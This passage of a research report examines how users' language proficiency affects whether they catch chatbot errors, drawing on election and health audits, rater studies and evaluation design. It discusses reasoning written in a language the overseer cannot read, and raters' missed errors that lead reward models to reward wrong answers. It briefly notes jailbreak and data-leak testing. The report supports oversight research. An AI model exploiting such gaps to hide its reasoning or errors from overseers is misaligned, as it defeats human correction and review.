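Two audits of election information in the United States are better suited to comparing languages, because they put the same questions to the same models in both languages. The newer one, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. It tested six models in June 2026 with web search switched on, using 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, on topics such as registration, postal votes and proof of identity. Analysts compared the answers with official information from each state.

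| Accurate and complete answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, but accuracy depended more on the model than on the language. GPT-5.5 was more accurate in Spanish than four of the other models were in English. It gave 134 good answers in English and 123 in Spanish, a gap of seven points, but each question was asked only once, so part of that gap could be due to chance. The gaps of more than 20 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark are much too large to be due to chance.

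About two thirds of the overall gap came from incomplete answers, which were correct on the main point but left out something that could cause a person to lose their vote, such as a deadline or a required step. These made up 16% of answers in English and roughly 27% in Spanish. Answers with outdated or false information made up 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. That six-point difference makes such answers 50% more common in Spanish, not "6 percent more likely" as stated in the summary.

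Incomplete answers are a problem for readers at every proficiency level. Even a native Spanish speaker who reads carefully can't notice a missing deadline unless she already knows there is one. Some of the false answers would also be hard to catch. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. The sentence is easy to understand at A2 level, but only someone who knows the date, or knows that Americans vote on a Tuesday and checks a calendar, would see the mistake.

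The gap did not appear when De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims, for example about voting machines. The models rejected these claims about equally often in the two languages. Fact-checkers have refuted these well-known claims many times, so models may have learned the refutations well enough to repeat them in any language. Rules that vary from state to state and change between elections are harder to get right, and the official explanations may be longer or easier to find in English.

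These figures don't estimate how often American voters get bad answers, because the researchers chose states with recent changes in the law or past controversies, where errors are more likely. They reached five of the six models through the interface for software developers, which may lack the safeguards in the public apps. A team also had to judge completeness in two languages. To check the ratings, analysts compared side by side 300 answers to the questions where the English and Spanish ratings differed most. This could reveal Spanish ratings that were too strict, but not pairs of answers that had wrongly received the same rating.

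With these error rates, 18% in Spanish and 12% in English, the ratio in the rule for choosing a language is 1.5. A bilingual voter would therefore encounter fewer undetected errors in English unless the share of errors she missed was at least 1.5 times as high in English as in Spanish. The reading experiments found a lower ratio for people who know their second language well, but it might well exceed 1.5 for a voter with basic English.

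The older audit shows why some errors in Spanish are easier to catch than others. For Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* (October 2024), fact-checkers examined five models' answers to 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask. They found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. The rates aren't comparable with ISD's because the questions were different and the fact-checkers counted a broken link as an inaccuracy.

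When a question came in Spanish, the models often answered about the wrong country. In Arizona, a "federal only voter" is someone who hasn't supplied proof of citizenship and can vote only in federal elections. Asked about the term in Spanish, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and a voter in Phoenix would notice at once that this was no use to her. Asked in English, it said the term referred to voters in territories such as Puerto Rico, which is also wrong but much more believable, and so more likely to mislead. If many of the additional errors in Spanish were as obvious as the one about Mexico, the difference in missed errors between the two languages was smaller than the difference between 52% and 43%.

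Asking Llama 3 in both languages what "federal only voter" means would have alerted a bilingual user to a problem, because its two explanations contradict each other. But all five models answered in both languages that Runbeck, a company that prints and processes ballots, receives personal information about voters. Comparing those answers would only have made the user more confident in the claim, which a company spokesperson denied to the reporters.

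The Spanish answers had few links to trusted sources, and many of those were broken. In two cases, working links led to pages in English.

### Health answers in four languages

The best-known comparison of health answers across languages tested the first generation of chatbots. Chandra, Jin and colleagues put more than 2,000 medical questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and MedAlpaca, a model trained on medical texts, in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. According to results Georgia Tech announced in 2024, answers in the other three languages were 18% less correct, 29% less consistent and 13% less verifiable than those in English.

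MedAlpaca's training data were mostly in English, and more than 67% of its answers in the other languages were irrelevant or contradictory. A patient would probably notice many of these flaws, as with the answers about Mexico. ChatGPT-3.5 did much better, so its remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

No one should use these percentages to describe a chatbot in late 2026, but whether users are better off asking in English is still a relevant question. The paper's title, *Better to Ask in English*, was sensible advice about those models for a patient who reads English well. For the man in Leeds, its value would depend on how much of the English answer he understood, and his neighbour, who reads no English, could not use it at all.

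A repeat of the test would also need separate results for the questions where a small mistake is dangerous. If a newer model had closed the gap on common complaints but not on drug interactions, its average could look reassuring in all four languages.

### Recorded harm and inferred risk

These audits and the translation experiments are evidence of risk, but none of them documents a person who came to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the Proof News story as an incident. The story describes false answers that could mislead voters, but names no voter who missed a deadline or lost a ballot because of one. ISD likewise writes that 12% of the English answers could mislead people. In the translation experiments, the doctors who called a faulty translation life-threatening were judging what could happen to a patient, and the nanny who misunderstood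 the message about a nut allergy was playing a role.

To count as a recorded case of this harm, a report would have to establish that a chatbot gave someone a false answer, that the person didn't recognise it as false, and that acting on it hurt them. It would also have to give some reason to think that the person's limited proficiency contributed. Showing that the victim was an immigrant would not be enough, because a native speaker might have believed the same answer.

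Cases like this are unlikely to reach a database even if they happen often. A voter whose ballot is rejected may never connect the rejection with a chatbot answer from three weeks earlier. If she does, she has to report it to someone, perhaps in a language she writes with difficulty. A journalist or official then has to think her command of English is worth recording. Because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, a short list of known cases would be weak evidence of how common the harm is.

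The audits cover only the assistants' answers, including their wording and whether they contain links. Researchers write the questions in correct English or Spanish, so the audits can't show what happens when a person with weak English leaves out an important detail. They also can't show which language a bilingual person would use, whether she would notice an error or open a link and understand the page, or what she would do next.

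ISD's error rates alone don't show how many more people would be misled by asking in Spanish. At those rates, if 10,000 Spanish-speaking voters each asked one of those questions, about 1,800 would get outdated or false information in Spanish, compared with 1,200 in English. The difference in the number misled could be smaller than 600, because some voters would ignore an obviously useless answer and others would get a wrong detail about a rule that doesn't apply to them. It could also be larger. If the voters caught half of the errors in English and none in Spanish, 600 would believe a false answer in English and 1,800 in Spanish, a difference of 1,200. If they caught half in Spanish and none in English, asking in Spanish would leave 300 fewer people misled, even though the chatbot made more mistakes.

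## Reviewers, raters and rules: checking AI output on behalf of others

Some people check AI output on behalf of others, including hospital translators, officials who supervise automated decisions, and raters, whom developers pay to label data and compare chatbot answers. How well they read the language limits which errors they catch. An error they miss can reach everyone who relies on their check, whereas a voter who overlooks a wrong date in a chatbot's answer mainly puts her own vote at risk.

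### Reasoning text that the overseer cannot read

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but it can show a reviewer where something went wrong. Suppose a hospital pharmacist in Lyon checks a chatbot's advice on combining drugs. If the answer is in French and the reasoning is in English, she can check the reasoning only as well as she reads English.

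To find out how often this happens, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open models 370 maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. In a second round, the researchers wrote the first words of the reasoning themselves. For French, this was the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French". The model then tends to continue in the same language. The two largest models had these results:

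| | Reasoning in the requested language: instruction only | With the first words supplied | Correct answers: instruction only | With the first words supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-32B, competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Distilled-R1-32B, advanced science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Distilled-R1-32B, school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, competition maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
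| Skywork-OR1-32B, advanced science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

When the researchers forced them to reason in a particular language, both models lost about a third of their correct answers on competition maths but little or nothing on school maths. The loss was largest on hard questions, where a reviewer has most reason to read the reasoning.

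The averages include English, in which Distilled-R1-32B almost always complied. In the other ten languages, it complied only about 41% of the time on competition maths. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the differences well. When the question and the instruction were both in Russian, the model nearly always reasoned in Russian. Given French, it reasoned in English 97% of the time, and given Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80% of the time. Qi and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because when the model switched languages, it nearly always switched to English or Chinese, the two most common languages in that data.

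Whether it is worth forcing a model to reason in the overseer's language depends on how well the overseer reads English. On the science questions, doing so raised the error rate of Distilled-R1-32B from 59.7% to 66.6%. An overseer who can't read English, and so catches no errors in English reasoning, would miss fewer errors with reasoning in her own language if she caught more than about 10% of them. But she would also get seven fewer correct answers per hundred questions. An overseer who reads English well would get less accurate answers and no benefit. The model could instead reason in English and have the text translated afterwards. This keeps the accuracy, but the overseer then can't tell an error in the reasoning from an error in the translation.

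Training can change the language a model reasons in. After Qi and colleagues trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 extra examples in each of Japanese, Thai and Telugu, it kept to the requested language more often, but its accuracy still suffered. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in Japanese. It did so on every question, even when the instructions were in English, and kept up with English-reasoning models on most benchmarks but not all. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of training the same model. In its example, one version reasons at length in English before answering a Spanish question, while the other reaches the same answer with shorter reasoning in Spanish. The loss of accuracy may therefore come more from how developers train models than from the languages themselves.

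The mismatch also appears in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) examined 15 responses per language from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model. All 15 Chinese responses contained reasoning, mostly in Chinese. Nine Japanese responses contained reasoning, and in seven of those the reasoning was mostly in Japanese. Only seven Thai responses contained reasoning, and in all seven it was mostly in English. A Thai doctor supervising this model would often have had no reasoning to read, and would have needed English to follow the rest. The samples are tiny, and none of these models is a leading chatbot of late 2026. Some commercial chatbots show only a summary of the reasoning. Developers can provide this summary in any language, but the reader has to trust it.

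*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer separately from accuracy, because a benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't show which languages the model used.

### Raters who are still learning the language

Developers and researchers usually recruit native speakers to label data, but native speakers of many languages are hard to find. In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested whether learners could do the work. They recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian, from beginner to advanced. The tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, mark names, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and find the answer to a question in a passage. Some learners could use a dictionary, and others saw a machine translation next to each text.

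| | Correct labels out of 10 | Minutes for 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 4.1 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 6.9 |
| Learners with machine translation | 7.31 | 6.5 |

Learners with a dictionary made about 55% more mistakes than native speakers, and those with a translation made about 80% more. But most of the gap disappeared when three people labelled each item and the majority decided. Native speakers then got 19 of 120 items wrong, and learners 21.5 on average. Voting barely helped the native speakers, probably because some of the official answers were unreliable, as Yoo and colleagues found when they reviewed the errors.

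Intermediate learners (B1 to B2) did about as well as advanced ones, while beginners tended to fail on complex items. This suggests that B1 or B2 is enough for simple labelling, although the sample was small, with 36 people across three languages and four tasks.

Majority voting corrects a mistake only if the raters don't all make it. Learners misunderstood one Korean film review because a missing full stop ran together two remarks, that the story was difficult and that the film was worth watching. Idioms and cultural references can also mislead a whole group. Yoo and colleagues also trained models on simulated learner labels, and these did nearly as well as models trained on the official labels. But the simulation reproduced only how often learners gave each label, not which texts confused them. This matters because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas a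 model can learn a consistent misreading.

Judging a chatbot's answer is harder than these tasks, because the rater also has to know the subject or look it up. The learners also did worse on comparing sentences and finding answers in a passage, the two tasks closest to judging an answer. A rater at B1 might have trouble with hedges too. If she reads "may" as "fairly sure", as many of the students in Belgrade did, she won't reward a chatbot for correctly choosing between "may" and "probably".

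### How a missed error becomes a training signal

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, often learn from raters who see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.

Suppose one answer says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the other correctly says that it isn't. Raters who notice the error always choose the correct answer. Raters who miss it choose the wrong one 60% of the time, because it is shorter and sounds more certain. The wrong answer then wins this share of the comparisons:

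(1 − detection rate) × 60%

The usual statistical model of such choices sets the difference between the two scores to the natural logarithm of the correct answer's wins divided by the wrong answer's wins. With these invented numbers, the reward model learns the following:

| Raters who notice the error | Comparisons won by the wrong answer | Score advantage of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 2.0 |
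| 20% | 48% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 54% | −0.2 |

When raters catch 20% of errors, training gives the chatbot almost no incentive to be correct. Below about 17%, training rewards the error. The threshold depends on how attractive the wrong answer is. If raters who missed the error chose between the answers at random, they would never favour the wrong answer overall, but the correct answer's advantage would shrink towards zero as detection fell.

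How many errors raters catch can affect how many the chatbot makes later. A pharmacist who reads Portuguese perfectly may get more wrong answers from the chatbot because the raters who checked its Portuguese answers read the language badly or knew nothing about warfarin.

Developers can avoid human raters where a computer can check the result, as in maths and programming, but not for most medical or legal advice. They can have another model look for errors, though the automatic detectors in earlier tests did worse in Hindi than in English.

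### The American rule on machine translation

For some texts, American law requires a reviewer who knows both languages. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform of 2010, prohibits discrimination based on national origin, among other things, in health programmes that receive federal money. One of the regulations under it, 45 CFR 92.201, covers patients with limited English. As eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* sets out, a hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three cases:

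- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language

Discharge instructions for a patient on warfarin would very likely qualify. The hospital must provide the translation for free, and the patient may decline it.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has explained the requirements in a letter, which the law firm McDermott Will & Emery summarizes in *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. According to the summary, employees who merely describe themselves as proficient don't meet the translation requirements. This standard is stricter than the one in several of the experiments on bilingual readers, which relied on self-ratings. The summary also says that the review must happen "as soon as practicable". That might allow a hospital to hand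 over an urgent translation and correct it later, when the patient may already have acted on it.

The review clause applies when a hospital has a chatbot translate an English leaflet. It less clearly applies when the hospital's chatbot composes an answer in Spanish, because a translator has no original text to compare it with. The hospital would still have a general duty to give patients meaningful access. The regulation binds health programmes, not patients, so it does not protect people who consult a chatbot at home.

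The rule is in force, although a federal court struck down other parts of the same regulations in October 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which concern gender identity and do not include Section 92.201. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination.

Enforcement may still weaken. In July 2026, HHS ended liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law, for disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, written for aged-care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The translator requirement therefore stands, but bad translations usually harm patients unintentionally, and HHS no longer treats that kind of harm as a violation of Title VI. A new Section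 1557 rule is also on the government's agenda. The Center for Reproductive Rights, in *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), expects it to change the provisions on sex discrimination, though the government had not published the text as of July.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is not specific to translation, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

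The article doesn't mention language. It arguably implies language competence, because an overseer who reads the output poorly can hardly interpret it correctly. But it doesn't set a level of competence, require a test, or require a model to reason in the overseer's language.

High-risk systems include some that help officials decide on asylum applications. An official in Germany might have to oversee a system that assesses whether an applicant's evidence is reliable. If the applicant's statement is in Tigrinya and the system works in English, the official can overrule the result at any time but may have no good way to know when he should. Translation can fall outside the strict rules, because a recital of the Act (one of its explanatory paragraphs) lists translating initial documents as preparatory work that may not count as high-risk. A general chatbot that answers a question about painkillers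 isn't normally high-risk either.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include asylum decisions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply, and those standards could still address language.

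### The case for review and its price

When HHS introduced an earlier version of the translation rule in 2016, it argued that machine translation could cause serious misunderstandings in medical documents. The trade publication Slator quotes the department as warning of "highly unreliable translations for certain languages". Systems have improved since then, but even a small error rate per sentence adds up over a page. If 2% of sentences contain a harmful error, and errors occur independently, a sheet of 20 sentences has a 33% chance of containing at least one. At 8%, the rate an older study found for Google Translate into Chinese, the chance is 81%. The doctors who knew no Chinese missed many such errors, even with automatic aids.

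A qualified reviewer can still miss errors, since people overlook wrong words even in their first language. The American rule specifies who must review a translation but not how, and it sets no minimum detection rate.

The cost of review depends on the number of languages as well as the number of pages. Suppose a hospital discharges 30 patients with limited English a day, and each patient's sheet takes 20 minutes to review. If all the patients read Spanish, two translators could do the ten hours of work. If the patients read 15 different languages, the hospital needs access to 15 translators, most of whom would have little to do on any one day. Remote services can share translators between hospitals, but patients who leave at two in the morning may have to wait or go home with nothing in writing.

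For small languages, there may be no translator available to review the output. These languages also tend to have the worst machine translation, so the review requirement is hardest to meet where patients need it most. Yoo and colleagues point out that Irish has about 73,000 daily native speakers but more than a million learners, and suggest recruiting learners where native speakers are scarce. An intermediate learner with a dictionary might well notice that a leaflet has "started" where the original has "stopped", but she would be less reliable on idioms and on the exact strength of a warning. She could flag doubtful sentences for a translator to check first, but under the American rule the translator would still have to review the rest of any critical text.

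Hospitals could also prepare standard texts. A translator can check a warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin once in each language, and the hospital can then give it to every patient who takes warfarin. This removes most of the cost and delay of checking general warnings, but not of checking details specific to one patient, such as a dose that a doctor changed that morning.

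## How an evaluation can measure missed errors by language and proficiency

The missed-error rate, the share of answers that are wrong and that the user doesn't catch, depends on both the model and the user. Developers mostly test the model. They publish the results of tests done before release in system cards, which are documents that describe a new model.

### What developers and governments test now

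Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 94.0% accuracy on a test of general knowledge, averaged over 42 languages, from French to Chichewa. The average would be the same if 40 languages scored 95% and the other two scored 74%. Speakers of those two languages would get about five times as many wrong answers as speakers of the other 40.

In the card, Anthropic also reports one overall rate for harmful requests in seven languages and doesn't break down its test of factual errors by language. It warns that most of its automated search for misbehaviour is in English, so the results underweight problems that appear more readily in other languages.

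The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users flagged. These cases are realistic, but people flag only the errors they notice. If a model gave 100 wrong answers in each of two languages, and users flagged 50 in one and 20 in the other, a test built from those flags would contain fewer errors from the language whose users miss more. OpenAI also runs a test of difficult conversations modelled on real ones, and says the GPT-5 version covered multiple languages. That test's main score is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so an answer with a wrong date could pass.

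In 2025, Singapore led a more direct comparison of languages by AI institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The participants belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered them. Both a third model and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable.

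Human raters judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Results were weakest on jailbreaking. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

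The AI judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages, so if only the judge had scored the responses, its mistakes could have created an apparent gap. Its most common mistake was to accept responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice anyway. The human ratings are also limited because most languages had few annotators and the reported results come from a single run.

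The annotators worked from a guide, and "acceptable" meant safe and relevant, so the exercise didn't measure what users notice. The annotators did flag hallucinations, but some were obvious. For example, when asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father, one model switched to English and gave the actress Reese Witherspoon's birthplace.

In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which would be impolite. A study of readers could test whether learners mistake indirect refusals for permission, as they might.

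More recent work has focused on other risks. A summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a challenge in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI apps leak data in English and regional languages. They found inadequate protections across languages. The challenge again tested the apps rather than their users.

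### Choosing readers and answers

To measure missed errors, researchers have to show people chatbot answers and record how they respond. A study could recruit one group that grew up with Portuguese and learned English later, and another that did the reverse. Each group would include readers from A2 to C1 in their second language, and everyone would judge answers in both languages.

Without the second group, the researchers couldn't tell the effect of English from the effect of reading in a second language. Some invented detection rates show why:

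| Readers | Answers in Portuguese | Answers in English | Loss in second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese speakers with B1 English | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| English speakers with B1 Portuguese | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

On average, readers lose 15 points in their second language. Errors are also five points easier to catch in the English answers, perhaps because the English text is clearer. This reduces the Portuguese speakers' loss to 10 points and increases the English speakers' loss to 20. A study of Portuguese speakers alone would therefore put the effect of reading in a second language at 10 points. The calculation assumes that reading in a second language lowers both groups' scores equally, so the groups have to be equally proficient in their second languages.

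Researchers can start with real chatbot answers that experts have confirmed as correct. They make a copy of each answer with one false detail, such as "Ibuprofen is also safe", and translate both versions. Bilingual specialists then check that the false detail is equally believable in both languages. The mix of errors also has to be the same in both languages, since wrong names are easier to spot than unsupported statements, at least for GPT-4o. This produces four versions of each answer (right or wrong, Portuguese or English). Each participant sees one version of each answer, and each version goes to a quarter of the participants.

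The experts also have to decide which country the answers are for. Canada's institute rated the Cantonese responses in the joint exercise by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Vij and colleagues note that the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Medical advice also depends on the country. Brazilians commonly take dipyrone for pain, but it isn't licensed in Britain, so advice to take it may be useless there.

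The share of wrong answers should be high enough to test each participant on several errors, but low enough that they read much as they normally would. If half the answers were wrong, participants would soon start checking each one closely. If 5% were wrong, a set of 40 answers would contain only two errors. At 25%, it would contain ten, though participants would probably still be more alert than at home. The researchers shouldn't tell participants the share.

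Carefully translated text with planted errors also lacks the clumsy phrasing that can warn a native reader. Testing a smaller set of wrong answers, exactly as the model wrote them in each language, would show how much that phrasing affects whether readers catch errors.

### Recording what people do

Participants should make a decision after reading each chatbot answer. For example, they could imagine that they take warfarin and have back pain. After reading the answer, they choose between taking paracetamol, taking ibuprofen and calling a pharmacist. They can then search the web, while software records which pages they open, in which language and for how long. Finally, they confirm or change their choice.

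The researchers wait until then to ask whether anything in the answer was wrong and, if so, which sentence. Asking earlier would prompt people to look for errors, just as a questionnaire about certainty makes readers look for hedges. The researchers ask for the sentence because someone may reject the answer for the wrong reason, such as distrusting paracetamol when the error is about ibuprofen.

Recording each step separately shows where users fail to catch errors. Two groups might each act on half of the wrong answers, one because they suspect nothing and the other because they try to check the answers but can't follow the English pages they find. A clearer warning could help the first group, and links to Portuguese sources could help the second. The overreliance risk in Rathi and colleagues' study can't show this difference, because participants chose whether to use the chatbot's answer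 or look it up themselves without seeing what the chatbot had answered.

Participants should learn all the correct answers before they leave, so that nobody takes false advice about medicines home with them.

### Separating proficiency from other differences

Many earlier studies relied on participants' ratings of their own proficiency. People tend to compare themselves with those around them, so the same level of English may be rated good in one town and poor in another. Confidence also affects the ratings. Someone who overrates her English may also overrate her ability to spot errors and so check less carefully, which would make it look as though good English makes people careless.

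Even random mistakes in the ratings make differences between groups look smaller. If B1 readers catch 40% of errors and C1 readers catch 60%, but a quarter of the readers in each category belong in the other, the study will find rates of 45% and 55%, which is half the true difference. A short reading test, scored on the CEFR scale, would avoid much of this problem. Participants should take one in each language, because some people speak their first language at home but have rarely read it.

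Subject knowledge is harder to measure. Participants tested after the experiment may repeat what they have just read. Testing them beforehand can alert them to the topic, unless the test takes place weeks earlier and mixes the important questions with others. Researchers could instead invent a medicine and give everyone the same page about it, translated into each participant's first language, so that all of them have the same facts available when they read the chatbot's answers. This setup is less realistic, since real users often ask a chatbot because they have no such page.

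A person's education stays the same when they switch from Portuguese to English, but B1 and C1 readers may differ in education. First-language results help account for this difference, as in Purpuri and colleagues' study. For example, B1 readers might catch 65% of errors in Portuguese and 45% in English, and C1 readers 70% and 62%. The groups differ by 17 points in English, but they already differ by 5 points in Portuguese, so about 12 points are due to their English or something closely tied to it, such as the language of their schooling. A nurse who trained in English may know some medical terms only in English.

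Culture affects how people read hedges and perhaps how willing they are to say that an answer is wrong. If all the B1 readers came from Brazil and all the C1 readers from Portugal, the study couldn't separate the effects of culture and proficiency. Each level should therefore include people from both countries, and a larger study could add speakers of other first languages.

Researchers should also ask participants how often they use chatbots, and in which language. Someone who has used ChatGPT only in English has had no chance to learn how it fails in Portuguese. Researchers can't randomly assign years of experience, but they can compare participants with similar habits and randomise which language each participant uses first.

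Whether to adjust for such differences depends on the purpose. A health service that wants to know how many wrong answers its B1 readers miss should use the unadjusted rate, which includes errors missed because of little schooling. A developer who wants to know whether simpler English would help needs to estimate how much of that rate is due to language.

### Telling weaker detection from greater trust

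A user who flags every answer as wrong catches every error, so the detection rate alone can't show how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate. The detection rate, which the theory calls the hit rate (H), is the share of wrong answers that a user flags. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of correct answers that the user flags.

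The theory assumes that every answer raises some amount of suspicion, and that a reader flags it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers raise more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their averages:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, −0.84 for 20% and −1.41 for 8%. The threshold, measured from the average correct answer, is −z(F).

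In this invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in each language, and 80 of them are wrong:

| Readers | H | F | d′ | Threshold | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Portuguese | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.84 | 24 | 184 |
| In English, group A | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 40 | 184 |
| In English, group B | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 40 | 74 |

Both English groups miss 40 errors, but for different reasons. Group A is as suspicious as the Portuguese readers but worse at telling errors from correct output. Group B tells them apart about as well as the Portuguese readers but trusts the chatbot more.

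A warning such as "This chatbot makes mistakes, so check important answers" could help group B. If it lowered their threshold for flagging an answer until they caught 70% of errors, they would also flag about 19% of correct answers, much like the Portuguese readers. If group A lowered their threshold enough to catch 70% of errors, they would flag about 38% of correct answers, or roughly 350 out of 920. Group A needs something that makes errors easier to see, such as an answer in Portuguese or a comparison with a reliable source.

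The same calculation changes the interpretation of Fernandes and colleagues' results on Portuguese speakers of German. The early bilinguals missed fewer errors in German, but their d′ was about 1.02 in German and 0.98 in Portuguese, so most of the difference came from a greater tendency to report errors in German. For the late bilinguals, d′ was about 0.81 in German and 0.55 in Portuguese, which suggests they detected errors better in German. These values are approximate because they were calculated from group averages.

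If someone flags all ten wrong answers, z(H) is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and half a miss, so that H becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The formula assumes that suspicion varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. Researchers can check this by asking participants how sure they are about each judgement.

A participant may have a high threshold for reporting errors without trusting the chatbot too much. He may suspect that a sentence is wrong but find it rude to object, or worry that his own English is at fault. Having participants rate each answer privately would reveal some of this doubt.

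### How many people a study needs

Small studies can easily miss differences that matter. Suppose that C1 readers catch 70% of errors and B1 readers 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with no more than a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. The number of judgements for each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

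The first number comes from the 5% limit and the second from the 80% chance. Only judgements of wrong answers count towards the 353, because correct answers don't affect the detection rate. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, each group has to judge about 1,400 answers.

With ten wrong answers per person, this might seem to require only 36 people per group. But one person's judgements resemble each other, since a careful reader tends to be careful throughout. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the number by:

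1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong answers each person judges, and ρ measures how similar one person's judgements are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs about 670 judgements from 68 people per group. With ρ = 0.2, it needs 99 people per group. Each extra answer per person adds less information than the last, so it is usually better to recruit more people. The errors should also vary, or the result may depend on the ten particular sentences used.

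Comparing the same people in two languages usually takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups, because each person's general carefulness cancels out. The most useful question is whether switching to English lowers detection rates more for B1 readers than for C1 readers, but answering it takes more data. It involves four detection rates instead of two, so for a difference of the same size each rate needs about twice as many independent judgements. Each group supplies two of the rates, one per language, so it has to make about four times as many judgements in total. In any design, halving the difference that researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

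### Reporting the results

A system card could include a table with one row for each combination of language and tested reading level. Each row would give the model's error rate, readers' hit and false-alarm rates, how often they checked, what they finally did, the number of readers, and the margin of error. The table should list dangerous errors separately from trivial ones.

The missed-error rate in the table should come from unedited answers from the model, since planted errors may be easier to spot. Planted errors are best for comparing groups of readers.

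The table also needs regular updates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Claude Fable 5.1 ten weeks after the older model's system card. Human studies are hard to repeat that often. Readers' habits probably change more slowly than models, so a developer could retest the model's error rate at each release and the readers once a year.

### Cost and small languages

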